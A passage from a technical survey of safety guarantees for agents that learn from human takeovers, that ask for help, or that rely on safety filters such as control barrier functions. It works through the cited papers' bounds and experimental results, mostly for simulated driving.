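| Gamepad, PVP | 19% | 21 | 92% | 1.31 |
| Keyboard, HACO | 48% | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Keyboard, PVP | 37% | 76 | 86% | 0.90 |

Peng and colleagues attribute HACO's failure with the gamepad to extreme inputs rather than timing. People tend to push the stick all the way, and HACO's scores for human actions have no upper limit, so the car learns to make extreme steering movements. PVP's targets of +1 and −1 keep its scores bounded. The extreme inputs are a systematic error, so more gamepad data would contain more of them.

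The comparison is statistically weak. HACO ran once per device, and its 36% with a wheel is far below the 83% that Li and colleagues reported, also with a wheel. That gap is larger than the gap between any two devices in the table.

With PVP, the supervised car crashed about six times as often when the supervisor used a keyboard instead of a wheel. If crashes are a proxy for unwanted actions, the discounted failure count at γ = 0.99 is 0.03 with the wheel and 0.19 with the keyboard. But once the cars drove without supervision, the one trained with the keyboard crashed less, at 0.90 crashes per episode compared with 1.54 for the one trained with the wheel.

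### A learned gate that decides when to ask

Another way to deal with bad timing is to stop relying on people for it. In Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), a second learned program, the gate, decides when the person should drive. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, assume that people judge driving better than they do it. When the gate calls for help, the person does three things:

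- drives for a few steps (four in the main experiments)
- says whether the request was justified
- says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one.

The comparisons train a reward model, which the gate uses to predict whether the car or the person would do better from the current state. As in RLIF, the car learns only from a penalty just before each takeover, not by copying the person's driving.

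The guarantee for the supervised policy is

supervised reward ≥ better of (person alone, car alone) − 2ε_r / (1 − γ)²

where ε_r is the reward model's largest error in any state and action. To derive it, add up an error of ε_r per step over a discounted episode, which puts the predicted total off by at most ε_r/(1 − γ). The gate compares two such predictions, so it can choose the worse driver when the difference is up to 2ε_r/(1 − γ). Doing so at every step multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

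At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error ε_r of 0.001 allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100, and the bound is vacuous once ε_r reaches 0.005. The appendix restates the theorem without the factor of 2, although the proof there produces it. A corollary that bounds safety costs contains the same mistake.

For the unaided policy, the published bound on the loss is twice as large, 4ε_r/(1 − γ)², or 40 in this example. Its proof drops some minus signs and, read literally, would imply that the car always does better than the person. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound, but only if the trained car triggers no takeovers. The car then drives exactly as the supervised policy does, so it loses at most 2ε_r/(1 − γ)² compared with the person. A car that copied the person would trigger no takeovers, because the gate would predict the same total for both drivers.

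The guarantee assumes nothing about the person's reactions or driving skill, but it still depends on their judgement through ε_r. If people never mark down close passes of cyclists, the reward model is wrong by the full cost of a close pass. Even if that cost is only 0.005 per step, the bound guarantees nothing. Xue and colleagues also found that the reward model doesn't generalize well to the states the car tends to reach, because it learns only from stretches that people drove. The gate needs accurate predictions in those states too.

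The AGSA tests in MetaDrive used students with little or no experience of the simulator, and added random control delays and bursts of extra speed. Each method trained for 20,000 steps, with three runs per method. A safety violation here is a collision or a departure from the road. The last column corrects for distance as before.

| Method | Steps needing human attention | Violations in training | Test success | Violations per test episode | Per 100 points of reward |
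|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.05 | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.90 | 2.3 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.78 | 2.2 |

AGSA's cars reached their destination about twice as often as the others and needed much less human attention. They had more violations per episode than RLIF's cars, but the difference disappears after correcting for distance. PVP's success rate fell from 86% in the keyboard test to 17% here, partly because it had half as many training steps.

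AGSA also did well in simulated robot tasks where partly trained programs stood in for clumsy humans. Its performance depended on how long each takeover lasted. On a hopping robot, its average score fell from 94 to 31 when takeovers lasted ten steps instead of four. The comparisons came from the true reward, so the simulated humans could control the robot badly but never misjudged which behaviour was better.

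## What can be guaranteed when corrections are sparse?

The takeover bounds assume that somebody watches the whole time, so each hour of driving costs an hour of attention. Suppose the person instead watches a fraction f of the steps, picked without regard to what the car is doing. The car errs on a fraction u of all steps, and the person misses a share m of the errors on the steps they watch. Every error on an unwatched step gets through, so the missed-takeover rate is

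κ = u(1 − f) + ufm = u(1 − f(1 − m))

The table shows how much κ adds to the bound on the discounted failure count when u = 0.001, m = 0.05 and γ = 0.99.

| Steps watched | κ | κ/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.000145 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.000525 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.000905 | 0.091 |
| None | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If a person looks away for a tenth of the time, the term nearly triples. A person who watches only a tenth of the time removes less than a tenth of the risk. Paying closer attention while watching hardly helps, since a risk of 0.09 would remain even if the person missed nothing during that time.

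Which steps the person watches matters much more. If the 10% of steps they watch contained 80% of the car's errors, the term would be 0.024, the same as if they watched a random 80% of all steps.

HACO's theorem is stricter because Li and colleagues assume that κ holds in every state. If the person never watches at roundabouts and the car errs on 30% of its steps there, κ is at least 0.3. The bound on the discounted count is then at least 30, no matter how rarely the car reaches a roundabout.

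Sparse takeovers also give the learner less to learn from. Li and colleagues asked a person to take over less often and to drive for longer each time. The car trained this way reached its destination on 40% of test drives, compared with 83% for the car trained with HACO's usual short, frequent takeovers. This was a single run, and it changed both the number and the length of the takeovers. HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover, so either change could have weakened the signal.

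### Stretching one correction over several states

One way to learn more from each human takeover is to guess where else the correction applies. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts once a second where the car will go if it holds its current action for ten steps. The screen shows this path as a row of dots, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash.

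During a takeover, the learner records that the person's action is better than the car's, both in the current state and in the next L states on the predicted path. With L = 4, each step the person drives produces five comparisons, so 2,900 steps of human driving produce about 14,500. The car trains on these comparisons and also copies the person's actions directly.

The added labels are guesses, since a sharp left turn may be right now and wrong half a second later, when the cone is already behind the car. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states but makes more of the labels wrong. In the simulator, success was highest at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds ahead. One bad correction by the person also becomes five bad labels.

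The theorem bounds how much less reward the unaided policy earns than the person:

shortfall ≤ U/(1 − γ) · [√((e + 4(βM + ln 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist]

- U is the most that a single choice of action can change later reward.
- e is the training error, measured as the car's loss on the comparisons minus the person's.
- β is a scale factor in the training loss, set to 0.1 in the experiments.
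- M limits how far apart the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state can be.
- δ_pref is the error in the guessed labels.
- δ_dist is the total variation distance between the states in the comparisons and the states that the unaided policy visits.

The shortfall can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is vacuous once the square bracket reaches 1. For a driver who brakes with probability 0.99 and continues with probability 0.01, M is at least 4.6, and the bracket is 0.51 even with perfect training, perfect labels and no distribution shift. A label error of 1% raises it to 0.70. A smaller β shrinks the leftover term, βM²/8, but magnifies the effect of label error. The shorter version of the theorem in the paper's main text omits the leftover term.

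The last term is worse because it depends on where the car will go once it drives alone, which nobody knows during training. It can also grow as the car improves, because the comparisons describe states on the way to a crash, and a car that has learned to avoid those states spends its time elsewhere. In MetaDrive, a state consists of 259 numbers, and exactly the same state almost never recurs. The distance between a finite list of such states and the states of a later drive is therefore close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

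After 10,000 steps with a human supervisor, the car trained with this method succeeded on 76% of test drives without help, compared with 46% for PVP, 11% for HACO and 95% for the human driver. The person drove for 29% of the training steps, compared with 49% under PVP, and the session took 12 minutes. In a separate test with a trained program as the supervisor, success fell from 81% to 42% when the researchers removed the comparisons and kept only the copying.

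These figures measure arrivals, and the comparison with other methods leaves out collisions. The person also had to check every predicted path, so the method requires fewer corrections but no less monitoring.

### Why the agent needs help, and why help isn't enough

If the person isn't watching, the agent has to recognise when it needs help. DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner visits, which is too many labels when corrections are sparse. But an agent that never asks for help can't have a general guarantee.

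*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 for as long as the agent repeats it, while action b leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it picks a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one of them.

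Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or start again after each episode. Some definitions of success also avoid it, by judging the agent only on what it could still achieve. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a definition counts an agent in the trap as optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

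The agent can learn which of the two worlds it is in by asking a single question, but a few questions may not be enough when situations keep changing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that if an agent's questions become rare over time, its chance of catastrophe tends to 1 in the worst case. This holds even if the person it asks would never cause a catastrophe.

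The proof divides a line of situations into sections and independently chooses which action is right in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong action carries only a small risk of catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong half the time. Over the million steps, the risks add up to about 11, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

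The agent therefore also needs a way to apply old answers to new situations, and each of the following guarantees assumes one.

### Asking when models of the person disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts with a list of possible models of the person. Each model gives a probability for every action after every history. The learner assigns each model a weight, which is its confidence in that model, and updates the weights as it sees the person act. It treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones.

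For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any serious model assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that the person will brake with probability 0.9 and continue with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for continuing, which add up to 0.7. The learner hands the decision to the person with the remaining probability of 0.3. This is the cautious model of a human described earlier as a remedy for the weaknesses of KL penalties.

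If the true model is on the serious list, it's easy to see why this is safe. Let h(a) be the person's own probability of action a, and let θ be the chance of asking. The learner takes action a by itself with probability at most h(a), and the person takes it after a question with probability θ · h(a). Therefore

probability of action a ≤ (1 + θ) · h(a)

An action that the person never takes has probability zero, and no action becomes more than twice as likely as it would be if the person were acting. Any cap on single actions weakens over a long run, so this one stays useful only if asking becomes rare.

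The guarantees apply to a single run with no restarts, in an environment that responds in the same way whoever acts. Let w be the weight that the learner gives to the true model at the start. The true model stays on the serious list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The sum of θ³ over all steps is, on average, at most

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

so the chance of asking eventually becomes small. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays on the list with 99% probability, but the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10^15. Since θ³ is at most 1, this allows the learner to ask at every step for 15 million years at ten steps per second.

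Another theorem limits how likely an event can become under the learner if it is rare when the person acts alone. With the same numbers, the theorem guarantees a probability below 1% over 1,000 steps only if the event's probability when the person acts alone is at most about 10^(−34,000,000). In practice, it therefore protects only against things the person never does.

The learner did far better in a toy experiment. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million models to consider, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those.

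Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. The list of models has to include the true one, which they consider infeasible in many settings, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. The result also covers only the supervised policy, since the learner may need the person at any time.

### An advisor who never falls into a trap

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent also sees a reward, so unlike an imitator it can learn to outperform its advisor. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing a world with finitely many states and actions, and how the advisor behaves in it.

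The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state. They never take an action that destroys long-term value, and they take a best action with at least some minimum probability, such as 10%. The agent can therefore treat anything the advisor might do as safe:

1. It samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and works out the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, it acts, and otherwise it lets the advisor choose.
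3. It updates its beliefs, drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and samples again after a set number of steps.

The agent loses a share of the best possible reward that is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. The number of times it delegates grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If its planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

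The bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions, an advisor who picks a best action at least 10% of the time, and ordinary mistakes that cost about one step's reward, the bound on the loss is about 90 · (1 − γ)^(1/4) if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. It falls below 100% only when the agent looks ahead about 64 million steps, or 75 days at ten steps per second, and reaches 1% only when the agent looks ahead 20 million years.

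The condition on the advisor is also fragile. If the advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a fatal action by mistake, a correct hypothesis assigns that action a positive probability, so it passes the agent's safety check. The agent could then regularly choose an action that the advisor would take only in a rare lapse.

An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), allows for "corrupt" states in which neither the advisor nor the reward is reliable. It requires the advisor never to lead the agent into one. Kosoy calls this requirement "unrealistic for humans in the real world" because it assumes the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe.

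### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' 2024 method requires a measure of how similar two situations are, but no hypotheses about the world, and it allows infinitely many situations. The person, whom they call a mentor, has a fixed policy that may be imperfect. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was.

A learned model predicts what the mentor would do. Before acting on the prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor gave the same action when asked in a past situation within distance r of the current one. If not, the agent asks the mentor.

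The key assumption is local generalisation. If the mentor's answer in one situation is used in another at distance r, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L · r compared with the mentor's answer there. When the predictor is wrong, the agent still takes an action that the mentor chose somewhere nearby, so the error adds at most L · r to the risk. If the predictor is wrong at most R times, adding up gives

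extra chance of catastrophe ≤ L · r · R

Suppose the risk changes by at most 0.001 for each metre of difference between situations. If r is half a metre and there are 20 wrong predictions, the extra risk is at most 0.01.

The predictor makes few errors only if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The 10,000 independent sections in the impossibility proof violate this condition. Local generalisation is also necessary, because without it a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can reliably avoid every such departure while rarely asking the mentor for help.

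A smaller r makes each error less harmful but requires more questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions needed to cover all situations grows as (1/r)^n. In the 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues choose r so that the extra risk over the whole run and the share of steps with a question shrink at the same rate, about T^(−1/(2n+2)) for a run of T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

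| Numbers describing a situation | Value after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 259, as in MetaDrive | 97% | 10^1040 |

At ten steps per second, 10^8 steps take about four months and 10^12 take over 3,000 years. Raw sensor readings are a pessimistic choice, because any description of the situation works if local generalisation holds for it. The agent doesn't need L or the full description, only the distance to the nearest relevant question. To make the guarantee useful for a car, someone would still have to find a distance measure that depends on only a few features and captures everything relevant to danger.

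The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent's average reward shortfall per step, compared with the mentor starting from the same state, tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help.

The proof relies on the agent never seeing the risks. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so a single run satisfies the safety bound for every pattern of risk the assumptions allow. Plaut and colleagues choose patterns that represent the chances of moving from one state to another. They then divide the shortfall into a part from reaching worse states and a part from taking worse actions.

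Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, so under the bound its risk of catastrophe can be as high as the mentor's plus the extra risk. In both papers, the mentor also answers before the agent acts. A cleaning robot can stop and wait for an answer, but a car half a second from a crash doesn't have time.

### When the person's answers are noisy

Plaut and colleagues' agent records every answer as the mentor's policy, so one mistake by the mentor permits the wrong action everywhere within distance r. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) covers learners that choose when to query a noisy expert.

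A simple case shows how much noise costs. Suppose there are two actions and the person names the right one with probability 1/2 + g, independently each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2ng²). Getting this below 1% takes about 2.3/g² answers:

| Chance that one answer is right | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 60% | 231 |
| 51% | about 23,000 |

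A learner with a limited budget does best to avoid asking questions on which people are almost evenly split. This is harmless when both actions are fine, such as passing a parked van slightly earlier or later, but risky when people are torn because the situation is hard, as when judging whether there is room to overtake.

The calculation also assumes that the learner can ask about the same situation repeatedly. A learner in a moving car rarely can, so it has to pool answers from similar situations, which again requires an assumption about similarity.

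### Setting the threshold from past data

A deployed robot needs a rule for how uncertain it must be before it asks for help. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a sample of past situations in which a person has marked the right action. For each situation, the designer calculates a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the robot's model gave to the right action. With 99 situations and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

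In a new situation, the robot lists every action whose score is within the threshold. If the list has only one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help. Ren and colleagues' KnowNo (2023) applies this to robots that use a language model to propose their next steps.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The right action is therefore on the list at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. If people always answer correctly, the robot acts wrongly at most 10% of the time.

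That 10% is an average over situations. If a tenth of situations involve cyclists, the robot could be wrong in all of them and right everywhere else. The guarantee also averages over possible samples of past data. With 99 past situations, the true success rate for a particular sample has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%, so an unlucky designer could have a robot that succeeds only 86% of the time.

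Guaranteeing that catastrophes are rare takes far more data. A target of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 labelled situations, because with fewer the threshold would exceed every recorded score and the robot would always ask. The target also applies to each decision separately, so to cover a whole drive, the designer would have to collect data from whole drives and use the worst score from each.

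Learning also causes distribution shift, because each correction changes the policy and the old sample goes out of date. ConformalDAgger, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. In a simple version of such a rule, the threshold q changes after each decision by

η · (miss − target)

where η is a step size and "miss" is 1 if the right action was off the list and 0 if it was on it. Adding up the changes over T decisions shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by the total change in q divided by ηT. If scores lie between 0 and 1, q can't move by more than 1 + η in total. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 decisions, the miss rate is therefore within 1.1 percentage points of the target, whatever situations arise.

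When the person gives feedback on only a random fraction of decisions, dividing each threshold change by that fraction keeps the adjustment correct on average but makes the threshold vary more. Even with complete feedback, a 10% target miss rate allows about 100 misses in 1,000 decisions, and the rule doesn't limit the harm from any one miss.

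## Can a safety filter or a final test supply what the human signals lack?

Most of the bounds so far depend on how well a person drives, watches or labels, whereas a safety filter's guarantee depends on a model of the machine. The filter is a program between the policy and the controls that uses this model to predict the effect of each action and replaces any action the model predicts would be unsafe. SAILR's backup policy did a similar job during training, but a filter stays on permanently, so its guarantee doesn't require the policy to be safe without it.

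### A filter for one car and one lorry

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary lorry. The gap is d metres, the speed is v metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/10 metres, so the car's spare distance is

h = d − v²/10

As long as h is at least zero, the car can still stop in time. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set.

The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available action satisfies

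rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A car with plenty of spare distance may use it up quickly, but one with none left may not lose any more. The general definition, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), also covers states outside the safe set, so that a filter can bring a stray system back. These brakes can't do that, because once the spare distance is negative, no amount of braking restores it.

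If every action satisfies the condition, h · e^(αt) never decreases, since its rate of change is e^(αt) times (rate of change of h + αh). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt) ≥ 0

and a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the car, the gap shrinks by v each second and an acceleration a changes the speed, so h changes at the rate −v − va/5. The condition becomes

a ≤ 5 · (αh/v − 1)

Full braking (a = −5) always satisfies it inside the safe set. The table shows the limit at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with α = 1.

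| Gap | Spare distance | Highest allowed acceleration | Result if the policy proposes +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² | +1 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 |

The filter picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. With several controls, such as steering and braking, the condition usually has the form w · u ≥ c, where u is the list of control values. If the proposed u falls short, the nearest action that satisfies the condition is u + w(c − w · u)/|w|², provided that is within the controls' limits. At a gap of 50 m, w is −4 and c is 10, so a proposed u of 1 becomes 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, as in the table. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach with cars in mind, and the controller solves a small optimisation problem in real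 time.

The theorem covers the policy and the filter together, without a human driver. It guarantees no collisions with the lorry on any drive, however long, even if the policy always tries to accelerate. The human error rate and the missed-takeover rate don't appear in the theorem.

### What the model has to get right

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s². When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the lorry, the filter calculates that it has just enough room to stop, so the car brakes fully, but it still hits the lorry at 32 km/h. If the brakes are good but act 0.1 seconds late, it hits the lorry at 16 km/h.

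Designers can leave a margin for such errors if they know how large the errors can be. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that guarantees safety under bounded disturbances. It also presents a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

Sometimes no action is acceptable. At a gap of 50 m, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, but a van close behind may hit it if it brakes harder than 2 m/s². For systems with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give ways to check in advance whether safety conditions and control limits can conflict (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*).

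A filter can also stop a good policy from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies policies that would always reach their target without a filter. With one, they can come to rest somewhere else, circle forever or move away without limit.

### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

Finding a suitable h is easy for one car and one lorry but hard for most machines. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) fit h to recordings of safe behaviour. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves and has written down the plainly unsafe states, such as two aircraft being too close together.

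The method draws a small ball around each recorded state and treats the union of the balls as the region to certify. It then samples points from a thin layer around this region and labels them unsafe, whether or not they are. In the paper's two-dimensional example, h had to meet three requirements:

- at least 0.1 at recorded states, apart from those near the layer
- at most −0.3 at the sampled points in the layer
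- the expert's recorded action satisfies the barrier condition with 0.01 to spare.

These requirements concern only the sampled points, so the proof also needs a limit on how fast h changes between them. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance and every point in the layer is within e of a sample. Then h is at most −0.3 + L · e throughout the layer, which is negative if e is less than 0.3/L. In the example e was 0.033, so L had to be below 9. The same reasoning limits L to 6 around the recorded states. The barrier condition is stricter, because the margin by which an action satisfies it must change by no more than 0.6 per unit of distance.

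The human's recorded action is only a candidate, and the model is used to check whether it keeps the system safe. If the person acted recklessly, the fit may fail, but a fit that passes every check is valid however the person behaved.

Coverage is the hardest part, because the number of samples needed grows as (r/ε)^n for a region of width r, balls of radius ε and n state variables. With r = 1 and the example's ε of 1/60, two variables need about 3,600 samples. Two aircraft, each described by a two-dimensional position and a heading, have six variables in total and need about 47 billion samples, which would take about 150 years to record at ten per second. Robey and colleagues point out that experts visit only part of the state space, which reduces the number.

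They checked all the conditions in the two-dimensional example. The certified region was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The hole in the middle was safe but stayed uncertified because no demonstration went there. They describe an extension for enclosed areas like this.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the theory to models and sensors with bounded errors. They tested it on camera images in the CARLA driving simulator.

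### Hazards that are hard to write down

A filter can rule out hitting a lorry, because that corresponds to a set of states. It can also rule out passing too close to a cyclist, once somebody has chosen a minimum distance. Pushing in at a junction is harder to define, because it depends on who arrived first and what the other driver expected. A filter also can't specify what the passenger wants the car to achieve, so a car that stays parked satisfies it, just as it satisfies stop signals.

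Human signals can help fill in the missing set, but using them again requires assumptions about people. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example of a hazard that is easier to demonstrate than to define. Like the earlier methods that infer constraints from the rewards an expert passed up, their method labels a state unsafe if the expert avoids it but a reference controller that ignores safety would visit it.

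A neural network then learns a barrier function from these labels, but the function lacks the proof that Robey and colleagues' conditions provide. The table shows how often simulated machines using three learned filters crashed or entered a forbidden state.

| Task | Lindemann and colleagues' method | Yang and Sibai's method | Network trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing a round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
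| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car passing a square obstacle | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The older method's 0% came from extreme caution, as its robot reached the goal in only 10% of runs. For the quadrotor, much of Yang and Sibai's 17.1% came from a shortcut that sped up training, and without it the rate was 9.3%. With true labels the rate was about a sixth of that, so most of the 9.3% came from having to infer the hazard from demonstrations.

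Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, offer an "execution guarantee" for camera-guided robots that doesn't require defining hazards. Under this guarantee, a policy will achieve its own best success rate if the robot starts in a position where the camera can see the target and the image resembles the training images. A recovery controller makes small changes to the robot's actions to keep it in such positions. The method needs no model of the robot's dynamics, but it assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that nothing new blocks its view of the target.

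With a real robot arm sorting sweets, recovery raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. When the researchers disturbed the robot and added unfamiliar objects, recovery raised the same policy's success rate from 42% to 84%. These gains are useful, but the guarantee concerns success, not harm. An arm that succeeds 86% of the time and knocks over a glass in the other 14% could satisfy it. Under the formal definition, a robot that stays in the region will also reach its goal, so in the failed runs either the robot left the region or staying in it was not enough to reach the goal.

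The printed formulas need two corrections. The region is defined as the states where a score is at least zero, but it includes every state because the score is the product of two numbers that are never negative. A positive cut-off would fix this. The recovery condition also has the wrong sign, so at the edge of the region it allows the robot to move outwards or along the edge, but not back in.

### Staying near the expert's path

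Another approach is to prove that the machine stays close to where a safe expert would be. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) does this with two layers of control. The upper layer imitates the expert. The lower layer predicts where the machine should be, treats any difference from its actual position as a disturbance, and corrects for it.

The main assumption is that the expert's control makes nearby paths converge at a known rate λ. If each unit of control changes the state at a rate of at most g, and the machine's action error is at most e, the machine stays within e · g/λ of the expert's path, however long the run. For example, if g is 1 and the expert's control halves any deviation every 1.4 seconds (λ = 0.5), an action error of at most 0.1 leads to a deviation of at most 0.2.

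The learner has to keep its error small in states the expert never visited, so it copies both the expert's actions and their derivatives, meaning how each action would change if the state were slightly different. Simchowitz and colleagues' simplified example, where small steering errors grew exponentially, lacked this information. Recordings of a human driver also lack it, because they don't show how the person would have steered if the car had been 10 cm further left.

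By the triangle inequality, the average distance from the expert's path is at most the imitation error plus the error from disturbances. The bound on the imitation error shrinks roughly as log(n)/n with n recordings, but more data doesn't reduce the bound on the disturbance error. The theorem also assumes known limits on the disturbances, and it covers starting points from the recordings. If the average distance is at most 0.2 m, the chance of being more than 1 m off the path at a given moment is at most 20%, so the expert would have to keep well clear of any hazard.

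The researchers trained a policy on 20 recordings and simulated 100 runs. Disturbances made the system unstable when the upper layer worked alone, but with both layers it stayed near the expert's path.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add walls that the machine must not cross. If its state can differ from the prediction by a typical distance ρ, and the allowed risk of crossing one straight wall is δ, the predicted position must stay at least ρ/√δ from the wall. For a risk of 1%, that is ten times ρ. They tested this in simulations of a drone whose expert flew in a circle that touched two walls. Only the policy trained with this margin turned away from the walls. But training only penalizes a policy for breaking the margin, and they chose ρ by experiment instead of calculating it. They show the flight paths but give no violation rate,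 so the method improves training but doesn't certify the drone.

### Reachable sets as a takeover rule

A system's reachable set is the set of states it could be in at a given time. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) estimates these sets for an expert and uses them to decide when the expert should take over from a learner. Before training, the method runs the expert many times and fits an ellipsoid around its states at each time step. The ellipsoids form a tube, which the researchers computed at 80% confidence. The expert takes over when the learner gets too far from the centre of the tube and hands back control once the learner is well inside it.

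TubeDAgger switched control between the learner and the expert less often than LazyDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict when the learner needs help. On the simulated half-cheetah, TubeDAgger switched 84 times before the learner mastered the task, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger. A table in the appendix gives 31 and 316 for the same comparison. The appendix also lists more expert actions for TubeDAgger than for LazyDAgger on this task, so fewer switches didn't always mean less work for the expert.

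Lemmel and colleagues establish the safety guarantee after training. They call the learner as safe as the expert with probability p if a tube that contains the learner's path with probability p lies entirely inside the expert's tube. But the expert's tube can contain hazards. If a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, any ellipsoid around both routes contains the tree. Their optional check of the tube against known hazards would reveal this.

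The tube also depends on time, so a car that waits longer than usual at a red light ends up outside it. The experts in these experiments were trained programs, which can easily repeat a task. The method collects expert runs in batches of 512, and a person driving for 100 seconds per run would need about 14 hours for one batch.

### Training with a filter and driving without one

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use a safety filter to train a policy that then drives without the filter. After each training step that copies the expert, several safety steps move the policy's actions towards the nearest ones the filter would allow.

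They tested this on a simulated racing car. The car committed a violation if it strayed too far from the centre line or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The expert, itself a program, committed violations in 31 of 120 episodes.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Policy that copies the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
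| Policy trained with a safety penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Policy trained with alternating steps | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |
| Expert with the filter switched on | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |

The second row shows that safe examples don't guarantee a safe policy. Only the filter removed every violation, and it added less than 0.05 seconds per lap compared with the unfiltered expert.

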